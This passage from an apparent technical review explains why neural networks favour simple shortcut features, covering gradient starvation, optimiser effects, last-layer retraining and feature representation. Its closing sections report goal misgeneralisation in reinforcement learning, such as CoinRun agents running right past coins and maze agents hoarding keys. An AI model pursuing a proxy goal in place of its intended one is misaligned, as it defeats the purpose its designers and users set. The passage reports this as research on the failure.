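This factor is 0.5 when q is 0 and about 0.007 when q is 5. Once the ground gives a photograph a margin of 5, the photograph has about one seventy-fifth of its original effect on every weight, including those that could have learned the animal's shape. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for when features that are common within a class slow the learning of rarer ones.

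Starvation matters most when one feature takes longer to learn. Suppose shape and ground are both +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The network multiplies ground by a single weight, which starts at zero. It multiplies shape by two weights in succession, which both start at 0.01.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the ground weight reaches 2 after about 83 steps. By then, shape contributes only about 0.005 to the output, and the factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. The ground weight takes about 630 steps to reach 4, and shape then contributes about 0.3. If the factor had stayed at 0.5, training would have reached roughly the same point in 80 steps. Shape contributes more than the ground only after more than 50,000 steps. In this example, starvation delays the slower feature but doesn't exclude it, so which feature the network relies on depends on when training stops.

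In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a formal theory for very wide networks. They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with the log-loss when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples.

Their theorem describes where training ends, not how it gets there, and it includes a penalty on large weights. A strong feature can produce the same output with smaller weights, so the penalty may account for part of the effect. The theorem supports the claim that strong features suppress weak ones, but it does not show that the order of learning is the only reason.

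Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on points arranged in two interlocking curves. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the points slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and largely ignored the vertical one, although this left the boundary very close to some points. Longer training, several common methods for reducing overfitting and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

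Replacing the penalty on large weights with one on large outputs led the network to use the vertical coordinate as well as the horizontal one, because it could no longer keep lowering the loss by responding more strongly to the horizontal coordinate. This supports the starvation account, although the new penalty also changed which solution had the lowest total loss.

### Learning speed without starvation

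One feature can also gain a lasting advantage when no starvation occurs. Lim and colleagues showed this in February 2026, in the kernel analysis that produced the cluster weights described in the previous section. With the squared gap as the loss and a fixed kernel, the network's error splits into independent parts, each of which shrinks as

e^(−ηλt)

Here t is the training time and λ is the eigenvalue of that part, which sets how fast the network learns it. If one part has an eigenvalue of 10 and another an eigenvalue of 1, the first has less than 1% of its error left when the second still has 61%. Learning one part does not slow the other.

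Lim and colleagues proved that in linear networks, patterns shared by most examples have larger eigenvalues. If most cows stand on grass, the network learns "cow on grass" faster than "cow on sand". In small image networks, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues were likewise concentrated on the background or an added patch.

Training for long enough would remove a difference that came only from learning speed, but the cluster weights can still favour the common patterns after training ends. Lim and colleagues also analysed the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues used. As that penalty becomes stronger, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one that the squared gap produces, and that boundary can still favour the shortcut. A preference for large margins is therefore not the only cause of shortcut learning.

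Learning speed also does not always predict the final result. In their formulas, moving a cluster's centre further from zero raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight. Most of this analysis concerns near-ties, in which some examples break the shortcut. In an exact tie, the training data contains no information about how a linear network should treat a cow on sand. The part of the network's output that would decide this has an eigenvalue of zero, so training leaves it unchanged. This is why the starting weights determined the outcome in the two-weight network with equally strong features.

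### Gradient descent and sign-based updates

Adam, one of the most widely used training methods, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent slopes, so weights with small slopes can move about as fast as weights with large ones. In a simplified version, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, and the sign of its slope determines the direction. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares both versions with gradient descent.

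A small example shows how much the update rule can matter. Each training input is y × (3, 2, 2), where the label y is either +1 or −1. The first coordinate is feature A, and the other two together are feature B. Each feature alone predicts the label perfectly. The network is linear, with one weight per coordinate and no constant term, and all its weights start at zero.

The slopes of the log-loss with respect to the three weights are always in the proportion 3 to 2 to 2. If the learning rate is 0.1, the first step of gradient descent gives the weights (0.15, 0.1, 0.1). Later steps are smaller but in the same proportion. Sign-based updates raise all three weights by 0.1 at every step, so the weights stay equal. Both methods produce weights that classify all the training data correctly.

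In the input (3, −2, −2), feature A indicates the label +1 and feature B indicates −1. The table shows how each network responds, with the weights scaled to whole numbers.

| | Gradient descent | Sign-based updates |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions of the weights | (3, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Score on the training input (3, 2, 2) | 9 + 8 = 17 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Score on the conflicting input (3, −2, −2) | 9 − 8 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
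| Label on the conflicting input | +1, following A | −1, following B |

The data, network, loss and starting weights are the same, so only the update rule can account for the difference. Gradient descent gives the largest possible margin for a fixed sum of squared weights, while sign-based updates give the largest possible margin when the size of the largest weight is fixed. With the largest weight at 1, equal weights give a margin of 7, and the proportions from gradient descent give about 5.7. Vasudeva and colleagues cite proofs that the same contrast holds between gradient descent and Adam for linear classifiers in general.

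This linear case isolates the effect of the update rule, but it does not show a preference for simple functions. Both networks compute weighted sums of the same three numbers, and neither sum is simpler in any useful sense. With sign-based updates, the network relies more on feature B because that feature spans two coordinates, each with its own weight.

The result of sign-based updates depends on which coordinates represent the data, even when the information is the same. If we rotate the axes so that feature B lies along a single coordinate, the training inputs become y times (3, 2.83, 0), and the conflicting input becomes (3, −2.83, 0). Gradient descent still gives a score of 9 − 8, but sign-based updates now give 3 − 2.83, so the prediction follows feature A.

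### Adam in networks with hidden layers

Vasudeva and colleagues also studied a problem with two solutions, one simpler than the other. One class forms a single cluster on the left of a plane, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line, which uses only the horizontal coordinate, separates the classes fairly well. The best possible boundary bends around the left-hand cluster and uses both coordinates.

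In one analysis of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, gradient descent with very small steps aligns every hidden neuron with the horizontal axis, so the decision boundary is a straight line. Sign-based updates align the neurons with three directions instead, which produces a bent boundary closer to the best one.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a linear loss, −q. The slope of this loss does not shrink as the margin grows, so learning the horizontal coordinate cannot weaken the gradient for learning the vertical one. Gradient descent still learned the straight boundary, so something other than gradient starvation must cause this preference for a simple solution. However, the coordinates are not equally predictive alternatives, because the best classifier needs both. In experiments on such data with the log-loss, full Adam was also only about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage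 points more accurate than gradient descent.

Vasudeva and colleagues then compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam on six datasets in which a simple feature does not reliably predict the label. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the reported variation between runs. For every dataset except the artificial bit strings, this is accuracy on the group of examples the network classified least accurately, such as water birds on land.

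| Dataset | Simple feature | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR pictures | handwritten digit | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 14.2 ± 3.2 |
| Artificial bit strings | a single bit | 89.6 ± 1.9 | 97.9 ± 0.7 |
| Waterbirds | background | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA portraits | gender | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs | negation words | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments online comments | mentions of demographic groups | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

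Adam had the higher average on all six datasets, but the differences on Waterbirds and CelebA were within the variation between runs. The largest gain was about 26 points, on CivilComments, followed by about 13 points each on the MNIST-CIFAR pictures and MultiNLI. Adam is already the usual choice for language datasets such as CivilComments and MultiNLI. On the MNIST-CIFAR pictures, Adam still failed on most worst-group examples.

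None of these datasets has features that are exactly equally predictive. In the MNIST-CIFAR pictures behind the table, the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the vehicle always did. When the researchers raised the digit's reliability to 99%, accuracy on the worst group was 0.0% with SGD and 0.2% with Adam. Adam's advantage on this measure almost disappeared as the features became closer to equally predictive. That fits Shah and colleagues' finding that networks trained with Adam still relied on the linear feature when all the features were perfectly predictive.

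A seventh experiment does have two equally predictive features. Vasudeva and colleagues added a small red patch to pictures of the digit 0 and a green patch to pictures of 1 and 2, then trained networks to separate the 0s from the rest. Either the patch colour or the digit was enough to label every training picture. When the patch colours were swapped in the test pictures, a network trained with SGD labelled 66.6% of them correctly, and one trained with Adam labelled 86% correctly.

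Adam can therefore affect which of two equally predictive features a network relies on, possibly because a digit covers many more pixels than a 2-by-2 patch. As in the example with features A and B, giving each weight a step of similar size would help a feature that is spread over many inputs. If so, Adam's advantage here may come from the layout of the two features in the picture, and Adam might not help a network learn a complex feature confined to a few pixels.

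Batch size also had an effect on the three clusters, where Adam learned a less bent boundary when each step used 50 examples than when it used the whole training set.

### Changing the activation function

Another way to change the bias is to change the activation function, σ, inside each neuron. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a computer search to design new activation functions for particular datasets. They represented σ as about 50 connected straight segments whose heights could vary. An inner loop trained a network with σ fixed, and an outer loop adjusted σ to improve the trained network's results on separate validation images.

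One experiment used pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, with ten classes in all. During training, both halves predicted the label equally well. A standard ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and it scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then designed one activation function to favour the digits and another to favour the photographs. Networks with the second function relied much more on the photographs, although they were trained on the same pictures.

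This shows that gradient descent does not inevitably produce a preference for the digit. But the photograph-favouring function came from validation pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label. Those pictures supplied information missing from the training data about which feature the researchers wanted the network to use.

The effect also weakened as training continued, and eventually even these networks came to rely mainly on the digits. Their accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a ReLU network trained on pictures in which only the photograph was informative. Changing σ affected which feature the network used early in training more than which one it used at the end.

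Teney and colleagues attribute the simplicity bias to the architecture rather than to SGD. Their main evidence comes from tabular data, such as records of electricity prices. They randomly changed the weights of trained networks and measured the complexity of the functions the networks then computed. The best network, which used activation functions they had designed for the task, computed much more complex functions after these changes than a ReLU network did. Complex functions were therefore more common in the best network, at least near the trained solution.

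Some tasks needed more unusual activation functions than others. On ordinary image classification, a search that started from ReLU produced a smooth function much like those already in wide use, with little or no gain in accuracy. On 16 tabular datasets, where ReLU networks often do worse than decision trees, the new functions closed the gap by allowing sharper changes in the output. A bias towards simple functions seems to suit image classification better than many tabular tasks.

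### How much each explanation accounts for

Abundance is the best explanation of the broad tendency towards simple functions. It accounts for the behaviour of untrained networks and the partial success of random search, and it predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned from seven-bit strings. However, it cannot explain why Adam and gradient descent give different results in the same network, because both methods have the same weight settings available and each setting computes the same function whichever method finds it. It also cannot explain the results in the wide matrix networks, where gradient descent finds simple solutions that random sampling misses.

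It is also unclear how far abundance explains the preference for colour over shape in pictures. A direct test would estimate how many of the weight settings that fit the tied pictures rely on colour and how many rely on shape. Scimeca and colleagues' basin measurements come closest, but they covered only the weight settings around networks that already relied on a cue.

The path that training takes explains these differences between methods. Starvation is only one way the path can matter, and it requires a loss whose slope shrinks as examples become easy. It therefore cannot explain why gradient descent learned a straight boundary with a linear loss, or why common patterns had a lasting influence under the squared gap. Hermann and colleagues' kernel argument, about how a ReLU network responds to the scale of each feature, also does not depend on starvation.

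A setting can affect which feature the network learns only by changing how common each function is or the path training takes, which are the other two explanations. The update rule changes only the path. The activation function and the spread of the starting weights change both, so experiments on them are harder to interpret. In Teney and colleagues' pictures, for instance, a new σ could have made functions that use the photograph more common, made the photograph faster to learn, or done both. The drift back to the digit suggests that learning speed was at least part of the effect.

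Teney and colleagues emphasise architecture and Vasudeva and colleagues emphasise the optimiser, but their findings do not necessarily conflict, because each group varied the factor it considered important. Vasudeva and colleagues' proof uses the same ReLU network with both update rules, so it cannot show what would happen with another activation function. Teney and colleagues trained all their networks with gradients, so their results do not rule out a contribution from the update rule.

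Results on longer training differ, and they don't support a general rule about stopping early or training longer. In the calculation with one fast and one slow feature, extra steps eventually favour the slow one. In Teney and colleagues' experiment, longer training favoured the simple digit. On the artificial bit strings, Vasudeva and colleagues found that networks learned the simple feature early with both SGD and Adam. Networks trained with Adam then largely replaced it with the complex feature, while those trained with SGD kept it.

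In a standard ReLU network trained by gradient descent with the log-loss, the abundance of solutions and the path of training usually favour the same feature. This may be why Shah and colleagues' experiments showed such a consistent preference, and why changing only the optimiser or the size of the starting weights did not remove it.

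## Whether the unused feature is still represented

Scrambling a feature, or testing off the diagonal, measures reliance, which is how far the outputs change when only that feature changes. Neither test measures what the network represents internally. Suppose a network that classifies cows and camels has two neurons in its last hidden layer, h₁ and h₂, and its output is 3h₁ + h₂. The first neuron is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and the second is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. A cow on sand gets −3 + 1 = −2, so the network labels it "camel", and swapping the animal never changes the label. In a second network, both neurons respond only to the ground. This network gives every picture the same label as the first, but contains no information about the animal's shape.

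Decoding tests whether a simple classifier can recover a feature from one layer's activity, so it distinguishes the two networks. In the first network, a decoder with weights 0 and 1 recovers the shape perfectly. In the second, no decoder can recover the shape better than chance, as long as its pictures include cows on sand and camels on grass. Without such pictures, a decoder could score perfectly by using the ground instead of the shape.

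A decodable feature may still have no effect on the output. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out that later layers can merge groups that an earlier layer keeps apart. Information may also affect the output before a linear decoder can easily find it, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026).

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used decoding to reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut. They trained the network as usual, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small set of examples in which the shortcut did not predict the label. They kept the earlier layers fixed, so the new layer could use only what the network already represented.

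One test took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on photographs in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. The network labelled only 38.4% of the worst group of test pictures correctly. When the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, it scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The network had therefore been responding to the bird in the original pictures too, but the background had more influence on its output. In a related test, the output for a whole photograph was roughly the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, much like the weighted sum 3h₁ + h₂.

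On the standard Waterbirds data, where about 5% of the birds appear on the wrong background, retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%, and on the CelebA portraits from 46.9% to 88.3%. The method had less effect on texture bias. After Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted pictures, the network classified images by shape rather than texture 34% of the time, up from 21%, but still far less often than a network trained entirely on those pictures.

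In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained network remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Where the surviving feature comes from

The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence about ties than it seems, because most of the network's ability to recognise birds came from ImageNet. An ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% accuracy on the worst group when given a new last layer. A network that started from random weights reached only 53.9%, even after retraining. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which is very few for learning to recognise birds from scratch. Networks that started from random weights did reach 85% on CelebA, but that data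 set includes exceptions to the shortcut, since about 1% of its portraits show blond men.

A test with coloured digits comes closer to making the two features equally predictive. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted handwritten digits into five classes, gave each class its own colour, and varied the share of exceptions. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

| Share of digits in their class's colour | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
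|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

With no link between colour and class, ordinary training gave 94.5%. So even when colour and digit were perfectly tied, the network kept a good deal of information about the digit, although its answers followed the colour. But training may not have produced all of that information, because a layer that passes on a digit's rough outline would let a decoder recognise many digits even if the network had not learned to tell them apart.

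Kirichenko and colleagues ran a control with pictures made of two halves. The top half was always a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. They trained a network on the top halves alone, then fitted a new last layer to the whole pictures. Although the network had never trained on the bottom halves, the new layer identified them with 92.5% accuracy for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles.

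In an exact tie, digits could be decoded from the network trained on both halves with about 99% accuracy, clearly better than from the baseline network, which had seen only the top halves. Clothing and vehicles could be decoded only about as well as from the baseline. When 1% or 5% of the training pictures broke the tie, decoding beat the baseline for all three. So there is no sign that a network trained on Shah and colleagues' digit and vehicle pictures learns anything about the vehicle as long as the digit always predicts the label.

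### The spectral analysis of digits and vehicles

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* returns to the same pictures with a method based on the weights. The weights of a layer form a matrix W, which a singular value decomposition splits into simple parts:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

For each i, the layer measures how far its input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by σᵢ, and outputs it along uᵢ. The directions with the largest σᵢ produce the strongest responses, and the thesis treats them as the network's most important features.

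After training a small feedforward network, the method records the three strongest input directions of every layer except the last. It then starts again from random weights and removes from each update the part that lies along the recorded directions:

G_new = G (I − VVᵀ)

Here G is the gradient for one layer, I is the identity matrix, and the columns of V are the blocked directions. Each further round blocks three more directions, for up to 50 rounds.

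The first round is ordinary training, and as Shah and colleagues reported, the networks' predictions did not depend on the vehicles. Swapping the digits produced nearly 100% errors, while swapping the vehicles made no difference. The two strongest directions in the first layer looked like detectors for the two digits. In later rounds, the networks relied on increasingly fine details of the digits and eventually began to use the vehicles, until swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of the pictures. The networks therefore used the vehicles only after the method had prevented them from using the digits in the usual way. The method also had to take account of each gradient's matrix structure, because the networks kept relying on the digits when it treated each gradient as one long list of numbers.

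The two studies therefore agree about reliance, but the thesis gives only weak evidence that ordinary networks represent the vehicle. A decoder that read the middle layers of five networks from early rounds identified the vehicle 65.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% for networks from late rounds and 50% for guessing. According to the thesis, these figures are probably too high because the decoder was nearly as powerful as the networks. Kirichenko and colleagues got 61.4% from a network that had never trained on vehicles. The architectures differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the 65.1% could easily reflect incidental information about the picture.

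### A tie inside a larger task

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, combined digits and photographs into images where the digit only partly determines the label. The four labels were car, cat, dog and truck. In training, one digit always appeared with cars and cats, and another always appeared with dogs and trucks. A network that uses the digit therefore only needs to tell vehicles from animals to find the label. For example, if the image has the first digit and shows an animal, the label must be "cat". Among animals, either the digit or the photograph is enough to tell cats from dogs.

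Du tested the trained network on every combination of digit and photograph. When a dog appeared with the cats' digit, the network called it a cat 99% of the time. It labelled only 49% of all the pictures correctly, but it distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time. It had learned to tell vehicles from animals by the photograph, since the digit did not separate them, and used the digit to choose the label within each group.

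Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained on the photographs without digits. So the original network represented some of the difference between cats and dogs or cars and trucks, but much less than it could have learned. Du describes such networks as working like a decision tree that uses the digit first and the photograph second. The network's answers fit that description, but they would also fit a network that processed both halves at once and combined the results.

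### Why a few exceptions matter

Exceptions keep up the pressure to learn the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated how much of that pressure remains once some of a network's neurons have learned the shortcut as well as the data allow. Let p be the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. With the log-loss, the factor that scales each example's effect on the weights is then 1 − p for the examples that agree and p for the exceptions. The average is

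p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The factor would start at 1/2 without a shortcut, so the shortcut shrinks the gradient towards the core feature to 4p(1 − p) of its normal size. That is 36% when p is 0.9 and about 4% when p is 0.99. In an exact tie, the gradient approaches zero during training but never reaches it, because the best possible output from the shortcut neurons is infinitely large.

Qiu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on parity features, with an unlimited supply of new examples. One group of neurons learned the simple shortcut, and another group later learned the core feature, even when p was 0.99. The shortcut neurons remained, and retraining the last layer worked mainly by lowering their weights relative to those of the other neurons.

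*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a problem in which the label depends on whether two particular bits differ, and a third bit, the shortcut, predicts the label with very rare exceptions. Neither of the first two bits predicts the label by itself. The paper proves that a two-layer ReLU network learns the shortcut exponentially fast. The resulting large margins then slow all further learning, and the weights that would compare the first two bits stay small. Even after enough examples to learn the comparison if the shortcut were absent, the network still gets almost every exception wrong.

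The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of bits grows, and it describes the network at a particular point in training. LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the comparison too, in separate neurons.

When two features in photographs are almost equally predictive, a network can keep some information about the less-used feature and lose the rest. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) blended a small digit into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs. The digit matched the label in 127 of every 128 pictures and was random in the rest. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures from random weights made errors on 48.4% of clean test pictures, compared with 7.0% when trained on clean data. Training the last layer on clean pictures and all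 the earlier layers on the skewed ones removed about 74% of the extra errors, leaving an error rate of roughly 18%. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute the remaining extra errors to core features that the earlier layers had lost, mostly in the deeper ones.

### Simple features take up more of the activity

A network can also represent two features very unequally even when it computes both perfectly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on 32-bit strings, with a separate output for each of two features. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The features were independent and the network had to report both, so it could not use one in place of the other.

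Researchers have measured how much of the variation in a layer's activity each feature accounts for. Suppose one neuron's activity is 3 times the easy feature's value and another's is 0.5 times the hard feature's value, with both features equal to ±1. The variances are then 9 and 0.25, so the easy feature accounts for 97% of the variation, even though a decoder can read both features without error.

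The trained networks showed the same kind of imbalance. Both outputs were 100% accurate on new strings, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the activity just before the output. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard feature.

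Easy features take up more of a network's activity than hard ones, partly because networks learn them first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap shrank but did not disappear. Rare features also took up less of the activity than common features of the same difficulty. Some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or even reversed these biases.

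How strongly a network represents a feature therefore does not reliably indicate how much the network relies on that feature. A researcher who examined only the main directions of activity could conclude that the hard feature was missing from a network that used it without error. The spectral method's assumption that the strongest directions in the weights are the most important features calls for the same caution, although Lampinen and colleagues measured activity, not weights.

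### A low weight or a missing feature

If a network represents both features, their relative weights determine which one decides the label. In the network with the output 3h₁ + h₂, the ground decides the label because its weight is 3 and the animal's is 1. Lowering the ground's weight to 0.9 would make the network label every picture by the animal, with no change to any earlier layer. The bird network that scored 38.4% on the worst group and 94% against grey also represented both features. Someone still has to supply pictures in which the two features indicate different labels, because the training data give no reason to lower the ground's weight.

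If the complex feature never forms, the digit weights grow until too little error remains for the network to learn a vehicle detector. Other settings of the weights would have used the vehicle, but training never reached them. The evidence from exact ties between digits and vehicles fits this account better than one in which gradient descent builds both detectors, compares them and discards the vehicle detector.

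Some networks fall between these cases. In some of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, training made a feature harder to decode, so the network lost information that it had at the start. But that information was a by-product of random weights, and the network had never used it to label anything correctly.

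## Reinforcement learning when two goals earn the same reward

The networks in the earlier sections mostly gave an answer to each input, and training compared it with the correct one. In reinforcement learning, a network instead controls something, such as a character in a video game. It receives an observation, such as the current screen, and outputs a probability for each available action. This mapping from observations to actions is the *policy*, and the program that acts on it is the *agent*. The designers write a rule that gives a numerical reward when certain things happen, without specifying the correct action for each observation. Training then makes actions that led to more reward more likely.

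In its simplest form, the policy-gradient method, training changes the weights after each action a that the agent took on observation x:

θ_new = θ_old + η G ∇ log π(a | x; θ_old)

Here π(a | x; θ) is the probability the policy gave the action, and G is the return, the total reward from that action to the end of the game. A large positive return makes the action much more likely the next time the agent sees something similar.

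Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor of nine squares, and a coin worth one point always lies at the right-hand end. Because direction and the coin's position are tied features, the goals "go right" and "go to the coin" are tied too. A policy for either goal takes four steps to the right and earns one point. The two policies produce the same actions on the same observations, so the rule above treats them identically. If someone moves the coin to the left-hand end, an agent following the first policy walks away from it.

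When a shortcut fails, a classifier gives a wrong label, but an agent can carry out a long series of skilled actions toward the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In what they call goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one it was trained on.

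### The CoinRun experiment

Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates unlimited new levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them, but the coin is always at the far right.

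Langosco and colleagues made the coin worth 10 points and everything else worth nothing. After training, they put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin slightly less often than an agent would miss an invisible one. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it, so its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava more successfully.

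"Go right" is only one description of what the agent learned. In training, the coin was always next to a wall, so "go to the wall" would have earned the same reward. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

Their training method, PPO, also trains a *critic*, a part of the network that predicts how much reward is still to come. The critic's predictions were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the critic and the part that acts had learned from the same games to respond to different things, and neither responded mainly to the coin.

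When the coin's position was random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could cope with coins anywhere. If running right misses about 41% of randomly placed coins, as in the replication, moving the coin in 2% of levels reduces that policy's reward by less than 1%. So in CoinRun, a small difference in reward outweighed whatever favoured going right. By contrast, Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a linear feature that was wrong for 5% of the examples, though most of the networks could memorise the exceptions.

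The preference was harder to change in a second game, a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. With the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the agent continued to use location until the region was quite large. The agent may have learned a mixture of the two goals that earned nearly full reward. Going towards the corner, then to the cheese once it was close, would have found the cheese every time in training, with only a slightly longer route. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that the agent preferred a simple goal to a more rewarding one.

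### Whether "go right" won because it was simpler

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, because they use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. They wrote that going right "appears to be easier" for the agent to learn, but did not test this.

The idea is plausible. A policy can favour going right by giving one button a higher probability on every screen, whereas going to the coin requires the network to recognise a small object and locate it. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online essay on which goals agents learn by default, gives the intuition that simple goals generally allow simple policies. However, a network's weights encode a policy, and a goal that takes two words to state may need a complicated policy. In CoinRun, both goals require the same jumping and dodging, so they differ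 in only part of what the network has to learn.

The order of learning could also explain the result. An untrained agent that happens to move right will sometimes reach the coin, even if it cannot recognise one. Training would then strengthen the movement to the right before the network could detect coins. PPO makes this behaviour more likely to last, because it scales each update by the difference between the actual return and the critic's prediction. Once the agent reaches nearly every coin and the critic predicts the return accurately, the updates become small and little further learning occurs, much as in gradient starvation.

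More frequent feedback may explain another of Langosco and colleagues' results. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded it only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Keys had been scarce in training, so collecting them nearly always led to reward.

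To show that simplicity decided the CoinRun result, researchers would need to measure simplicity separately from that result. They could train some agents with the coin in random places and others with no coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end, then compare how much training or how large a network each goal required. They could also make the coin bigger or brighter while leaving it at the end of the level. If simplicity or availability decides which goal the agent learns, the agent should start to follow the coin once it is easy enough to see. Repeating this with many random starts would show whether the preference is stable.

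### Mazes that rank the goals

Later experiments come closer to this in mazes where colour and shape predict the reward equally well. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this comparison was unfair. The game shrinks each picture before the agent sees it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most of the first 100 still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when a green line replaced the red one, many preferred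 the line, while others, trained identically except for the random seed, preferred the gem.

The explanation is that computers store images in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either channel. One that uses the green channel can also detect a green line, so it may appear to prefer the line's shape when it is following a colour. On a black background, roughly half the agents preferred red lines and half preferred green lines, and this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

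The researchers had designed the task so that following colour or shape earned the same reward, but many of the agents had instead learned to follow one of two equally rewarded colour channels. Chance determined which channel they followed, as it did which of the evenly matched features was learned in Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis. An experiment with only two candidate goals can therefore give a misleading ranking.

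Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested many more combinations. Their agents looked for an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and some then trained on a second object. This gave 108 agents, which they tested in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects. They gave every object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B was

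1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between two objects.

Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, the opposite of Langosco and colleagues' result. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. The studies used different objects, picture sizes and networks, so there may be no general answer to whether colour or shape has more influence.

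Brown and Young also modelled how these preferences form. In a simplified version of their model, each feature has a salience s and a weight w, and adds s × w to an object's value. Training raises the weights in proportion to s until the object reaches a fixed value. Suppose that value is 5, colour has a salience of 1, and shape has a salience of 2. If both weights start at zero, training on a red cross raises them to 1 for colour and 2 for shape, so red contributes 1 to the value and the cross shape contributes 4. The twofold difference in salience becomes a fourfold difference in influence, as it did with vivid ground in the cow and camel network.

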